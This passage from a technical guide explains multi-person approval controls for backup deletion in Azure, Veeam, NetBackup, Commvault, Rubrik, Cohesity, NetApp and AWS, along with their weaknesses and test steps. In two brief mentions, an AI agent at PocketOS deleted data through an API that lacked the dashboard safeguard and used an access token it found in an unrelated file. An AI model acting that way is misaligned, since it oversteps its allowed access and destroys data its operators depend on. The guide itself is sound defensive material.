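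| Delete backups in a vault where they have no role | Fails, because they lack permission on the vault |
| Delete recovery points under locked immutability | Fails, because no role can override the lock |

The approver reviewed one deletion correctly, but approving it allowed all four attempts to succeed. The same would happen if a thief were using an honest administrator's account.

Some of the effects outlast the grant. Azure may not remove the 83 payroll points until the following day. Removing the protection during the two-hour grant is worse. PIM withdraws the role on the Guard at 16:00, but the three vaults no longer depend on the Guard, so the administrator can delete backups without a second person's approval until somebody links the vaults again.

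Shortening the grant reduces the exposure less than it might seem, because PIM doesn't allow a maximum activation time below one hour. In a fictional scenario written by Microsoft, an attacker with one backup account weakens the protections, deletes every backup, removes the vault and deploys ransomware within 30 minutes. That pace is believable for anyone with a script.

Limiting what the role can affect is more effective. If Test, Finance and Files each had its own Guard, the same grant would have applied only to Test. The organization could also give each backup administrator a role on only the vaults they manage, since a permission on the Guard is useless without one on the vault.

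Resource administrators can also end the grant early. PIM notifies them when an approved role becomes active, and they can remove it at any time. In the example, if the approver had asked the requester to report back and then had the role removed at 14:10, the remaining 110 minutes of access would have been cancelled. Azure also sends built-in alerts when someone deletes backup data or reduces retention, so the approver can compare them with the request. An alert about payroll during a grant for a test server warrants an immediate phone call. These measures can only respond to a harmful operation, not prevent it.

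Backup vaults come closer to approval of a single operation. A user who deletes backups from one with PowerShell must first run a command that unlocks the deletion. Microsoft's *UnlockDeleteRequest interface* has a field for the resource to be deleted, and its *UnlockDeleteResponse interface* has one for when the unlock expires. But the requester enters the resource's name after the approver has granted the role, and the approver never sees that name. While the role lasts, the requester can repeat the command for other backups.

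### Testing the set-up

Testing should use a vault whose contents the organization can afford to lose, because a protected operation will succeed if the configuration is wrong.

1. List everyone who has Owner, Contributor, User Access Administrator, Backup MUA Admin or Backup MUA Operator on the Guard. Include roles that people hold through a group or through the subscription. No backup administrator should be on the list.
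2. List the operations the Guard protects, using the "list-protected-operations" command in Microsoft's *az dataprotection resource-guard*. The command takes one vault type at a time, so run it twice if the organization uses both.
3. Sign in as a backup administrator who has not borrowed the role and try to disable unlocked immutability, which is easy to turn back on. Azure should refuse. In Journey of the Geek's version of this test, a user with Contributor rights over the vault's whole subscription could not edit a backup policy.
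4. Try again from the command line. The PocketOS deletion went through an API that lacked the safeguard in the web dashboard.
5. Request Backup MUA Operator in PIM. The request should wait. If the role becomes active at once, there is no approver.
6. Have an approver refuse the request, and check that the operation still fails. Then approve a second request and check that it succeeds.
7. After the role expires, try once more. Azure should refuse again, and the vault should still have its Guard.

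These tests cover only the vaults that someone has linked. Azure Policy, a service that checks resources against an organization's rules, has ready-made definitions that find vaults without multi-user authorization. These definitions report such vaults but don't stop anyone from creating one, so someone has to read the results.

### What the Guard leaves open

According to Microsoft, Resource Guard does not cover actions a user takes directly on the source data. For example, if an approver refuses a request to delete the payroll server's backups, the requester may still be able to delete the server itself. The backups in the vault would then be the only copy, and the next request to delete them would deserve far more suspicion than the first.

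The Guard's list also omits some risky operations on backups, such as resuming protection after a long pause. It doesn't cover deleting the key that encrypts a vault either, because customers who manage their own keys keep them in a separate service, Azure Key Vault. The Guard can require approval for changes to the vault's encryption settings, but the organization has to restrict access to the key itself.

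Microsoft's ratings of backup security, which are "Poor", "Fair", "Good" and "Excellent", reflect these limits. A vault with multi-user authorization but no irreversible soft delete or immutability gets only "Fair". An "Excellent" rating requires multi-user authorization and either soft delete or immutability in its irreversible form.

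## Setting up approval in Veeam, NetBackup and Commvault

In Veeam Backup & Replication, NetBackup (now a Cohesity product) and Commvault, the second person approves a single operation, whereas a Resource Guard approver grants a period of access. When an administrator tries to delete the payroll server's backups, the software holds the command as a request until another person approves or rejects it. If nobody responds within a time limit, the request expires and the backups stay.

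Approving the deletion of a test server's backups permits only that deletion and doesn't give the requester or a thief any other access. The software also records the target, so a requester can't change its name by describing the machine as a test server. The sample request in Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization Request Expired* reads "Delete backup VM01", and the approver still has to know what VM01 is.

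A deletion that was harmless when it was requested on Monday may be dangerous by Friday if newer backups have failed since then, so approvers should check the state of the backups on the day they answer.

### Two working approvers must exist first

In *Four-Eyes authorization cannot be unchecked*, Stibor described turning on Veeam's control on a server with only one administrator account. Stibor couldn't turn it off again, because that needs a second administrator's approval, and couldn't add a second administrator inside Veeam, because adding a user also needs approval. Veeam's support desk rejected the case, which Stibor could file only as a user of the free version.

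A Veeam analyst replied that the software has a check to prevent this, and asked for the logs to find out why it had failed. He also suggested a workaround that required control of the accounts on the underlying server. This is a weakness of the whole design, because anyone who controls those accounts can create a second approver.

Veeam tells customers to have at least two users with a suitable role before they enable the feature. Each approver should sign in and find the list of pending requests before anyone turns the feature on, because one of the accounts may belong to someone who has left or has never signed in.

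In Veeam, resetting a user's multifactor authentication needs a second person's approval. If one of only two administrators loses the phone that produces their login codes, the other can't complete the reset, because the only person who could approve it is the one who can't sign in. A third account avoids this. eblack (2026), in *MFA and 4-Eyes Authorization for the Solo Admin*, suggests that administrators who work alone keep an account only for approvals, with its password and login-code secret stored offline in a sealed envelope. A team of two could keep the same kind of account as a spare.

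### Veeam: protected operations and approvers

An administrator turns on four-eyes authorization under "Users & Roles", in the "Authorization" settings, by selecting "Require additional approval for sensitive operations". From then on these operations need a second person:

- deleting backup files or snapshots, whether from disk or from the database in which Veeam keeps its records
- removing repositories (Veeam's name for the storage that holds backups)
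- adding, changing or deleting users and groups
- turning multifactor authentication on or off for everyone, or resetting it for one user
- changing the automatic logoff setting
- turning off four-eyes authorization

Service providers that host backups for customers also need approval to remove a hosted repository, and their customers need it to remove the provider.

The approver must hold the Veeam Backup Administrator or Veeam Security Administrator role. Requesters can reject their own requests but not approve them. Veeam lists each request in its console and emails the recipients in its global notification settings. Those recipients may not include the approvers, so someone should check.

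By default, Veeam rejects a request if nobody answers within seven days. Administrators can set this limit to between one and 30 days. Approvers can approve several requests at once, which saves time when a team retires 20 servers but makes it easy to overlook a production server among them. If another job is using a backup when the request is approved, Veeam doesn't delete the backup, and someone has to process the request again later.

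### Shortening retention in Veeam

Veeam's list of protected operations, which dates from March 2026, does not include shortening a backup job's retention period. Veeam has since extended the control. According to *Backup Repositories*, part of the release notes for version 13.1, it now also covers reducing or disabling immutability on two kinds of Linux repository, including the Hardened Repository, a locked-down server for storing backups. The log reference in Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization Enabled*, updated on 1 October 2026, has a new entry called "Update repository" but still none for a job's retention.

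The log reference also has a catch-all entry, "Other operations", so the missing entry doesn't prove that an administrator can shorten a job's retention without a second person's approval. Still, it is safest to assume so until a test on the installed version shows otherwise.

In *2-person-rule & notification for critical config changes*, Veeam customer Stumpf asked for a second person to approve manual deletion and any shortening of retention or immutability, arguing that attackers sometimes have access for weeks or months before they encrypt anything. A product manager counted this as another vote for an existing request. Veeam's documentation now covers second-person approval for deleting backups and shortening immutability.

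When an administrator shortens retention, Veeam removes the backups that have passed the new limit at the end of the next backup job, as a Veeam product manager explained in *Retention policy but different number of restore points*. If the administrator cuts a nightly payroll job's retention one afternoon from 90 days to seven, the company could lose 83 recovery points by the next morning.

Immutability limits the loss. According to the product manager who answered Stumpf, a shorter immutability period applies only to new backups, and the minimum on a Hardened Repository is seven days. The result of the payroll cut therefore depends on the immutability period already in force:

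| Immutability period | Existing daily points the cut can remove at once |
|---|---|
| 7 days | About 83 |
| 14 days | About 76 |
| 90 days | None |

An organization that wants all 90 points to survive a retention cut should set the immutability period to 90 days. Four-eyes approval doesn't override immutability, so nobody could delete those points early. On version 13.1, a second person has to agree before anyone can shorten the immutability period for future backups.

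### Scripts and interruptions in Veeam

When four-eyes authorization is on, Veeam blocks deletions through PowerShell (a scripting tool), the REST API and Enterprise Manager (a separate web portal) rather than turning them into approval requests. This closes the kind of route that the AI agent used at PocketOS.

This also stops legitimate work. Henke, a service provider, reported in *Four-Eyes Authorization with Enterprise Manager* that customers could no longer delete their own backups because their portal relied on Enterprise Manager. Scripts that delete old backups will fail too, so before enabling the control, administrators should find these scripts and decide who will delete the backups by hand.

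Approvals are also manual. In *Four-eyes powershell authorization*, Novak asked for a way to approve requests from a script. Veeam staff replied that an API would add another point of failure, and described the purpose of the feature as "being accountable for a manual informed approval".

In version 13.1, Veeam's AI agent can carry out some tasks, including repository management. Veeam says the agent's actions are subject to "workflow-based approval controls", which may not require a second person's approval. Before turning the agent on, an organization should test whether its riskier actions trigger four-eyes requests.

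In the discussion under eblack's article, one administrator wrote that the control is "a pain" during patching, so his team disables it and then enables it again. Disabling it requires approval, but until somebody turns it back on, any administrator acting alone can delete any backup that isn't immutable. An approver who agrees to this should set a time for turning the control back on and check the log to confirm that it was.

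### When someone controls the backup server

Four-eyes authorization runs on the backup server, so Veeam warns that it fails if an attacker compromises that server. A customer on Veeam's forum who kept backups on a disk attached to the server pointed out that someone could delete them from the operating system without approval. Another user recommended immutable storage, but added that an attacker with administrative access to the storage system could still wipe it.

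Veeam also sells the software as an appliance, a preconfigured system on which a second person can approve certain administrators' actions on the server itself. Veeam's *Performing Security Officer Tasks* describes a Security Officer who approves or declines administrators' requests, including those to stop a Veeam service, open remote command-line access or obtain temporary root access, which gives full control of the operating system. This protects better against a stolen server password than requiring approval for deletions alone.

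### NetBackup: tickets for expiring images

NetBackup calls a backup an image and deletes it by "expiring" it. Its multiperson authorization creates a ticket for each protected operation. A security administrator uses the web interface to choose which operations to protect. According to Cohesity's *Configure multiperson authorization*, the feature can't be set up anywhere else.

NetBackup offers a wider choice of operations that can require approval than Veeam does. Cohesity's *NetBackup operations that need multiperson authorization* includes expiring images, changing an image's expiration time and removing a hold that keeps an image from expiring. It also includes removing the retention lock on write-once storage, changing encryption keys, pausing protection for a machine and editing backup policies. Veeam's list leaves out encryption keys, although since version 13.1 the software logs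 an event when someone changes a backup encryption password.

**Retention.** Selecting "Image expiry" does not cover every way to shorten retention. Cohesity lists these operations as needing no ticket even when image expiry does:

- changing the length of time that a retention level (a numbered setting shared by many backups) stands for
- choosing a different retention level in a backup policy or a storage lifecycle policy, which sets where NetBackup puts each copy and how long it keeps it
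- using a command to cancel a storage lifecycle policy's unfinished work, which can mean that a planned second copy never exists

Selecting "Policy management" as well should make edits to backup policies require a ticket. Cohesity lists no option for the other changes, so an organization has to restrict who can make them. How urgent this is depends on whether changing a level affects existing images or only new ones, which a test image will show.

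In NetBackup, anyone with the built-in approver role or permission to view and update tickets can approve a ticket. Even administrators can't approve their own tickets, according to Cohesity's *Multi-person authorization process with respect to roles*. To decide on a ticket, the approver opens it and types its number, and can also add comments. Typing the number makes it harder to approve the wrong ticket by accident, but it doesn't show that the approver has examined the request. After approval, NetBackup schedules and runs the operation. For API key changes, however, the requester has to return and execute the approved ticket.

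A ticket expires after 72 hours by default. Cohesity's *Schedule expiration and purging of multiperson authorization tickets* gives an allowed range of 24 to 168 hours. Only the requester can renew an expired ticket. A ticket for a policy change blocks all other work on that policy until someone approves, rejects or cancels the ticket, or it expires. At the default setting, a forgotten ticket could therefore delay an urgent correction by up to three days.

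NetBackup also purges finished, rejected, expired and canceled tickets from its ticket database after 72 hours by default, so a manager who reviews approvals once a month would find almost none of them there. Raising the purge period to its maximum of 30 days has little downside.

**Exempted users.** A security administrator can exempt individual users from approval, which lets them expire images immediately without a ticket. Cohesity warns that if an attacker takes over an exempted account, the process "can be of no use", and its *About multiperson authorization* recommends having no exempted users. Since version 11.0, an administrator can limit an exemption to particular operations and a particular period. Adding an exempted user requires a ticket, so whoever approves that ticket is also deciding on every deletion the user later makes.

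**Scripts.** NetBackup supports approval for deletions from the command line, so a script that expires images creates a ticket and waits. This disrupts existing scripts less than Veeam's refusal does, but a script that relies on the space being free a minute later will still go wrong. Some database software keeps its own catalog of backups and can ask NetBackup to expire images while synchronizing the two. Those requests create no ticket, so they bypass approval. Cohesity points Oracle users to a separate setting that prevents this. Multiperson authorization isn't available to organizations that use NetBackup Access Control, a separate permissions system.

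### Commvault: a detailed retention list with a narrow default

Commvault has the most detailed published rules on retention of the three. Besides the changes from infinite to finite retention and from daily to weekly full backups, Commvault requires dual approval for:

- reducing the number of days or backup cycles for which it keeps data
- removing an extended retention rule (one that keeps selected full backups for longer) or shortening it
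- turning a copy into a spool copy, which holds data only until Commvault has copied it elsewhere
- keeping fewer snapshot recovery points
- switching between counting snapshots and counting days, in either direction

The last item on Commvault's list covers a reduction that is easy to miss. Replacing "30 days" with "30 snapshots" keeps the same number, but if snapshots are taken hourly, 30 of them cover little more than a day.

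By default, however, all this applies only to copies associated with Air Gap Protect, Commvault's own cloud storage. For backups on an organization's own disks, retention cuts don't require dual approval until an administrator enables an additional setting, nEnableDualAuthForReduceRetention. If a copy has Commvault's Compliance Lock, which prevents early deletion, further changes also require approval, wherever the copy is stored. These include changing which backups the copy receives and disabling the copy, either of which could leave it without new recovery points.

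Approvers need no special permission beyond membership in the approver group. According to Commvault's *FAQ for Multi-Person Authorization*, the group should have at least as many members as the number of approvals required. That minimum is one too few if the requester is also a member. If two approvals are required and the group has two members, a request from one of them leaves only one approver, and the request waits until it times out.

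According to Commvault's *Multi-Person Authorization to Minimize Insider Threat*, new members of the approval group must wait 24 hours before they can approve anything. The delay stops an attacker from adding an account and using it at once, and gives colleagues a day to notice it. An organization therefore has to add enough approvers before it needs them.

Commvault groups protected actions into "authorization operations". Administrators can't delete these, but they can disable one for 24 hours, after which Commvault turns it on again. Changing the configuration needs another administrator's approval. The automatic reactivation keeps the control from staying off if someone disables it for patching and forgets about it. During the 24 hours, however, one person could delete backups or shorten their retention, and the shorter retention would remain after the control came back on.

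**Exemptions.** Most authorization operations have their own list of users and groups that can bypass approval. When a service provider adds a new customer, Commvault doesn't enforce dual authorization for the first seven days, so that the customer can choose approvers. If the provider turns on "Allow Tenant Admins To Opt In", every customer user can make certain deletions without approval, unless that user has been configured to need it.

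### The three products compared

| | Veeam | NetBackup | Commvault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting backups | Needs approval | Needs a ticket if "Image expiry" is selected | Needs approval under the relevant authorization operation |
| Shortening retention | Not on the published list | Ticket for an image's date, and for backup policies if selected; none for retention levels | Detailed list, by default only for Air Gap Protect copies |
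| Weakening immutability | Needs approval since 13.1 on two kinds of Linux repository | Ticket if the write-once storage options are selected | Extra changes covered on copies with Compliance Lock |
| Who approves | Another backup or security administrator | Another user with the approver role or ticket permissions | Members of the approver group, after a 24-hour wait for new ones |
| Expiry | 7 days (1 to 30) | 72 hours (24 to 168) | Requests time out; check the limit on the installation |
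| Exemptions | None listed | Individual users, but Cohesity advises having none | Lists for most operations |
| Scripts and APIs | Deletion refused | Listed commands create tickets | Test each route in use |
| Turning the control off | Needs approval | Needs a ticket | 24 hours at a time |

### Testing the set-up

These tests need two people and a disposable machine with at least ten daily recovery points. If the storage is immutable, the points must be past their immutability period, or the test won't show whether the approval requirement works.

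1. Before enabling the control, have every approver sign in and open the list of pending requests.
2. Enable it, then ask to delete one recovery point. Check on the storage itself that the backup is still there, and check that every approver received the email.
3. Try to approve the request from the requester's account. The software should refuse.
4. Have the second person reject it, and check the storage again. Submit a new request, approve it, and confirm that the backup has gone.
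5. Set the shortest time limit and let a request expire. A customer on Veeam's forum who set one day found that expiry took almost two, and that the backup seemed to have disappeared although nobody had approved the deletion. A second test worked as expected. He was using version 12.1, and the thread doesn't establish what happened the first time, so this step is worth repeating after an upgrade.
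6. Shorten the retention period to seven days. If no request appears, run the next backup job and count the recovery points. In NetBackup, repeat this for a backup policy, a storage lifecycle policy and a retention level. In Commvault, use a copy outside Air Gap Protect.
7. Repeat the deletion from every script, command line and API that the organization uses. Veeam should refuse and NetBackup should create a ticket. If a backup disappears without either, the control doesn't cover that route.
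8. Ask to turn the control off, and have the second person reject the request.
9. Look for each step in the logs. Veeam gives separate event numbers to requests that someone creates (42402), approves (42403) or rejects (42404) and to those that expire (42405). It classes expiry and rejection as "Info", the same level as routine messages, so a monitoring system that forwards only warnings will miss them unless someone adds a rule for those numbers.

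## Setting up quorum approval at Rubrik, Cohesity, NetApp and AWS

Rubrik and Cohesity, which sell backup systems, and NetApp, which sells storage systems, also make a single operation wait until someone else approves it. All three can require several approvals. Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead uses a similar vote to decide who may restore backups after an attack.

### What a quorum policy has to cover

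A quorum policy has five parts:

- the scope, meaning the data or systems it covers
- the actions that need approval
- the number of approvals
- the time limit after which a request expires
- the rule for changing the policy itself

A mistake in one part can make the others useless. Leaving retention changes or the policy itself unprotected is as dangerous here as in Azure or Veeam. If someone sets up a second payroll server and nobody adds it to the scope, one administrator can delete its backups, even if the policy requires two approvals. It makes sense to check the scope and the list of actions before raising the number of approvals.

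### Rubrik: from pending to executed

In Rubrik's *Quorum Authorization*, the developer documentation for the feature, a request goes through these steps:

1. An administrator tries a protected operation, such as deleting a snapshot (a recovery point). Rubrik holds it as "pending".
2. An approver opens the request and approves or denies it, with an optional comment.
3. Once the request has enough approvals, Rubrik runs the original operation.
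4. If an approver denies the request or it expires, Rubrik discards it.

The default is one approval, so the requester and one approver are enough. An administrator can set a higher number for each policy.

A Quorum Authorization policy can require approval for changing or deleting an SLA domain, Rubrik's name for the policy that sets how often it backs up data and how long it keeps the copies. Shortening retention can therefore need approval. So can deleting backups, changing archive locations, pausing or resuming protection, and changing Quorum Authorization itself. A team that pauses backups for maintenance may need an approver at the end of the work before backups can restart.

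Administrators set the time limit and a reminder in hours. Rubrik's documentation gives 24 hours and four hours only as examples, so an organization should check the values on its own system.

Each policy has one of four scopes, and nobody can change the scope after creating the policy:

| Scope | What it covers | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Chosen machines or databases | Whether new ones are in the policy |
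| Cluster | Everything on one Rubrik cluster | Copies on other clusters |
| SLA domain | Everything under one retention policy | Whether moving a server to another domain needs approval |
| System configuration | Operations such as removing a cluster or replacing a node | Backups, which need a policy of their own |

A policy can protect less than its name suggests. One of Rubrik's sample policies is named "Snapshot Delete Protection" and described as "Require approval before deleting any snapshot", but it covers only one SQL Server database. An auditor who read only the description would think that deleting any snapshot required approval.

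Rubrik warns of "undefined behavior" if a script updates a policy without stating the number of approvals. Even a script that only corrects a description should send the number again, and someone should check the number in the policy afterwards.

### When software gives the approval

Rubrik lets service accounts approve requests. Rubrik states that "there is no restriction limiting approvals to interactive users".

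Many IT departments handle all their approvals in a ticketing system such as ServiceNow, and their managers may rarely sign in to Rubrik. Rubrik describes an integration in which ServiceNow regularly checks for pending requests and creates an approval record for each. A person clicks "Approve" or "Deny" in ServiceNow, and a service account passes the answer to Rubrik.

When a deletion goes through this integration, Rubrik's log records the service account as the approver. The person's name appears only in the comment, if the integration puts it there, and whoever controls the service account can enter any name. The log therefore can't be used to prove that two people agreed to the deletion, though they may well have.

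The separation between requester and approver now depends on ServiceNow. If ServiceNow lets administrators approve their own tickets, Rubrik receives the request from the administrator's account and the approval from the service account, so one person can look like two. A ServiceNow administrator could also change the integration so that it approves everything. Requiring two approvals may not help, because both could come from service accounts that the same person controls.

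Using stolen credentials is even simpler. The AI agent at PocketOS found its access token in an unrelated file. Anyone who found an approving service account's secret the same way, and also had a backup administrator's password, could both make a request and approve it.

An organization that uses the integration can reduce these risks:

- Set ServiceNow to refuse an approval from the person who made the request in Rubrik.
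- Keep the service account's secret away from backup administrators, and give the account no permission to delete backups.
- Compare the two logs every month. Each approval in Rubrik should match a ticket that somebody other than the requester approved.
- Add the name of the affected server or database to the ticket. Rubrik suggests filling in the requester, the type of operation and the request number, which would tell the approver that someone wants to delete a snapshot but not which one.

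An organization that doesn't need the integration should give no service account permission to approve.

Rubrik also lets administrators exempt named service accounts from a policy. A script that cleans up test backups every night might need this, because otherwise someone would have to approve the job each time. As with NetBackup's exempted users, an attacker who takes over the account can run the policy's protected operations without a second person's approval. The exemption applies to one policy, so the safest arrangement is to put the test data under a separate policy and exempt the script's account from that policy only.

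### Cohesity: quorum groups

Cohesity owns NetBackup, but its Cohesity Data Cloud backup platform has a separate control called Quorum Groups. In its security hardening guide, Cohesity (2026) recommends them for sensitive data operations. An administrator defines a group with an approval threshold and a time limit. If a request reaches the threshold in time, the platform runs the operation immediately.

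Cohesity's *Platform Security Pocket Guide* mentions predefined templates that identify privileged operations. It also lists quorum among the protections of FortKnox, Cohesity's cloud service for storing isolated copies of backups. Neither the pocket guide nor the hardening guide names the operations in the templates or gives a default threshold or time limit. The hardening guide refers readers to the product help for Helios, Cohesity's management console, for the supported operations.

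Before relying on a template, an administrator should therefore compare it with the organization's list of dangerous operations. They should specifically check that it covers edits to retention and changes to the quorum group's members and threshold.

As with PIM in Azure, colleagues can approve a request while another approver is still investigating it. Cohesity runs the operation as soon as enough people have approved it, so an approver with doubts should contact the others before looking up the server.

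As with Veeam, a quorum can't stop someone who controls the underlying servers. Cohesity tells customers not to give the same person the passwords for both the "admin" account, which runs the platform, and the "support" account, which opens the command line. Since version 6.8, sensitive support operations through remote command-line access also need a temporary, one-time approval from Cohesity's support staff. Without that approval, the customer's administrators couldn't perform these operations even if they all conspired, and neither could an attacker who had all their passwords.

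Physical access is harder to control. The guide warns that an attacker with unrestricted access to the hardware could destroy it. It recommends that people who can reach the machines, in person or through remote hardware management, don't also hold the passwords for logging in or starting the servers from different software.

### NetApp: rules that protect themselves

NetApp's control applies to its storage systems, so it can protect snapshots and whole volumes (sections of storage that hold data) even when the organization uses another company's backup software. According to NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP multi-admin verification*, the feature was introduced in version 9.11.1 of ONTAP, the systems' operating system. It isn't available with Cloud Volumes ONTAP.

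Setting up quorum approval means choosing a group of approvers, writing rules for the operations to protect, and then turning the feature on. Any administrator with suitable permissions can write the initial rules without approval, but every change to them once the feature is on needs approval. A second person should therefore read the rules before anyone turns the feature on, since people could later assume that a weak initial rule had been approved.

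Nobody can remove the rules that require approval to change the feature's settings, the membership of approval groups or the list of protected commands. A single administrator therefore can't turn the feature off, add an ally as an approver or take "volume delete" off the list.

With NetApp, the requester still has to run the operation after it is approved, whereas Rubrik and Cohesity run it automatically. Administrators set one time limit for approvers to respond and another for the requester to act. A short second limit prevents the requester from holding an approval and using it after circumstances have changed. A requester who changes their mind can also let the approval expire.

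NetApp's approvers can approve a request, veto it or ignore it, but they can't approve their own. They also need at least the permissions that the operation itself requires, whereas an approver in Azure may have no access to the vault. NetApp's approvers are therefore more likely to be able to examine the target, but each one adds another account that can request its deletion.

#### Commands worth adding

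The list of commands that can need approval has grown with each version:

| Command | Why it matters | Since version |
|---|---|---|
| "volume snapshot delete" | Deletes recovery points | 9.11.1 |
| "volume snapshot policy modify-schedule" | Can leave fewer recovery points | 9.11.1 |
| "volume recovery-queue purge" | Removes deleted volumes that someone could still have recovered | 9.14.1 |
| "cluster date modify" | Moves the clock | 9.15.1 |
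| "cluster time-service ntp server modify" | Changes a server from which the system takes its time | 9.15.1 |
| "volume rename" | Can move a volume outside a rule that depends on names | 9.17.1 |
| "security login password" | Can give someone an approver's account | 9.18.1 |

An attacker could make backups expire early without using the command that sets the date, by pointing the system at a time server that gives the wrong date. NetApp lets customers require approval for adding, changing and removing time servers, as well as for setting the date. According to its pocket guide, Cohesity counters the same attack without an approver by adjusting the clock gradually, which prevents sudden jumps.

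NetApp's documentation doesn't make clear which of these optional commands need approval by default. The command "security multi-admin-verify rule show" lists the rules in force. From version 9.20.1, according to NetApp's *Manage multi-admin verification rules for protected operations in ONTAP*, another command lists every operation the system can protect. Comparing the two lists shows which operations have no rule.

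#### Automation and exclusions

NetApp warns that the feature isn't meant for volumes or workflows with heavy automation, because every automated task would wait for approval. A script that deletes 50 old snapshots a night would produce 50 requests. NetApp suggests limiting rules to the volumes that people manage by hand and giving those volumes recognizable names.

Approval rules that depend on snapshot names can leave important backups unprotected. In an example from NetApp, a rule requires approval to delete a snapshot unless its name begins with "hourly", "daily" or "weekly". If a company kept 90 nightly snapshots of its payroll data under names beginning with "daily", any administrator could delete all of them without a second person's approval.

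An administrator might also get around such a rule by renaming a "monthly" snapshot so that its name begins with "daily" and then deleting it without approval. Organizations that use exclusions should require approval for renaming snapshots and volumes too. NetApp allows only one rule per operation, so all the exceptions for deleting snapshots have to go into the same rule, where a mistake is easy to miss.

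#### Turning it off through NetApp

Customers can ask NetApp Support to disable the feature without an approver's agreement, for instance if the only approvers have left the company. Without this option, an organization could lose control of its own storage system.

It also means NetApp's support staff can act as the second party, so an attacker might try to deceive them. An organization should ask what proof of identity NetApp requires for this request, and limit who can open support cases in its name. It should also treat any unexpected message about such a case as a possible attack.

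### AWS: approval to restore

AWS launched multi-party approval for AWS Backup on 17 June 2025. It works with logically air-gapped vaults, which are isolated and locked to prevent early deletion. AWS (2025) says the feature is meant to give approved accounts access to backups even when the account that owns them can't be accessed.

The approval team can let a separate recovery account restore the backups, but it doesn't decide on deletions. In AWS's example, an attacker takes over the account that owns the vault. The lock keeps the backups safe, but without the team, the company would have to ask AWS Support to restore its access to the account before it could reach them. Getting the team's approval to use the recovery account is faster.

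This choice affects how much harm a slow answer does. An unanswered request to delete backups usually just leaves some storage space in use, but an unanswered request for recovery access keeps the payroll system down. Approving recovery access by mistake is also serious, because whoever controls the recovery account can then read the company's data.

As of late May 2026, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* listed four protected operations for AWS Backup: creating access for recovery, revoking that access, linking an approval team to a vault and removing the team. The list didn't include deleting backups or shortening retention. An organization that keeps backups in ordinary AWS vaults therefore can't use this feature to require a second person's approval for deletions. It has to lock those vaults or withhold the permission to delete.

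#### Setting up the recovery route

AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends keeping the approval team in a second AWS organization, so that an attacker who controls the first doesn't control the approvers' accounts as well. In outline:

1. Create the second organization and turn on IAM Identity Center, the service that manages the approvers' logins.
2. Create the approval team and set the number of approvals. The team becomes active only when every person invited has accepted.
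3. Share the team with the account that owns the vault and with the recovery account.
4. Have an administrator of the vault's account link the vault to the team.
5. After an attack, request access from the recovery account.
6. If enough approvers agree, AWS creates an access point in the recovery account. The company can restore backups through it, but the access point holds no data that anyone could change or delete.

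The team must approve its removal from a vault, so an attacker who has taken over the vault's account can't quietly block this way of recovering backups first. The team must also approve changes to its membership and threshold, according to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*.

Approval teams exist only in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and vaults in other regions depend on it. A company planning for an outage in that region needs another way to reach its backups.

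#### How the team votes

A request stays open for 24 hours, and AWS treats a missing response as a rejection. In an example from AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, a team of five needs three approvals, and the operation runs as soon as the third arrives, regardless of the other two members' responses. AWS runs the operation with the requester's permissions, after checking that the requester still has them. Anyone who discovers a false request can therefore stop it by withdrawing those permissions before the last required approval.

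Approvers can see who made the request, from which account and region, and any comments, but these details don't show whether an attack is under way. Approvers should keep the recovery account's number somewhere they can reach without the company's systems, and phone the person in charge of the recovery before voting.

#### The one-time codes

AWS began requiring a one-time code for votes in February 2026 (AWS, 2026) and announced the same requirement for logically air-gapped vaults on 27 May (AWS, 2026). When an approver votes, AWS emails a six-digit code to the address registered in IAM Identity Center. The approver has ten minutes and three attempts to enter it.

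In the original design, an administrator of IAM Identity Center could reset the approvers' passwords, sign in as each of them and cast every vote. With the codes, that administrator also needs to read the approvers' email.

Emailed codes protect the vote only if the person who runs the logins doesn't also control the mailboxes, and in a small company one person may run both. The organization should also find out who can change the registered addresses, because an impostor with that access could have the codes sent elsewhere.

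An attack that shuts down the company's email would also stop approvers from receiving the codes when they need to approve a recovery. Their registered addresses should be on a mail service that will keep working if the company's main systems fail.

### The four products compared

| | Rubrik | Cohesity | NetApp | AWS Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What approvers decide | Deletions, retention changes and others | Sensitive operations; check the template | Protected storage commands | Access for recovery |
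| Approvals needed | One by default | Set for each group | At least one | Set for each team |
| Time limit | Set by the customer | Set by the customer | Set by the customer | 24 hours |
| After approval | Rubrik runs the operation | Cohesity runs it immediately | The requester completes it | AWS runs it with the requester's permissions |
| Changing the control | Can need approval | Check on the installation | Needs approval, or NetApp Support | Needs the team's approval |

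### Testing these set-ups

The tests for Veeam, NetBackup and Commvault apply to the deletion controls here too. These additional ones, again with disposable data, cover the weaknesses particular to each product:

1. In Rubrik, move a test server to an SLA domain with shorter retention and see whether a request appears.
2. If Rubrik takes approvals from a ticketing system, make a request and try to approve the ticket as the same person. The ticketing system should refuse.
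3. In Cohesity, set a threshold of two and give one approval. Nothing should happen, even after the time limit passes. Then try to lower the threshold alone.
4. In NetApp, rename a protected snapshot so that it matches an exclusion, and try to delete it. If the deletion succeeds without approval, add a rule for renaming.
5. In AWS, run a test approval. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced these in March 2026 to find approvers who have left or stopped responding. AWS counts an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response.
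6. Follow the test approval with a full recovery exercise. Request access from the recovery account, have the team vote without using the company's normal email or logins, and restore a server. A test approval alone shows that people respond, but it doesn't show that anyone can restore the data.

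## Choosing how many approvers are needed and who they are

An organization that uses a quorum has to choose how many approvals a request needs (k) and how many people can give them (n). Raising n makes it easier to reach an approver, but it also means more people might approve a harmful request by mistake.

### The chance that a harmful request succeeds

Suppose someone asks to delete the payroll server's backups and every approver ought to refuse. Each approver wrongly agrees with probability p, independently of the others, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The deletion goes ahead if at least k of the n approvers make the mistake:

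$$P(\text{wrongful approval}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i}(1-p)^{n-i}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly i people err, and the number in tall brackets is how many ways there are to choose those i people from n. Suppose p = 5% and two of three people must approve. There are three ways to choose the two people who err, each with probability 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, and all three err with probability 0.05³. The total is 0.00725, or about 0.7%.

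Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a bad request, independently of the others. If ten people review the request and any one of them can approve it, the chance that it goes through is about 40%. Requiring two approvals lowers this to about 8.6%, which is still higher than the 5% for a single named approver, so a second approval adds no protection against mistakes if the organization also lets ten people give approvals.

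These figures assume that everyone votes and that a refusal doesn't end the request. AWS counts votes in much this way.

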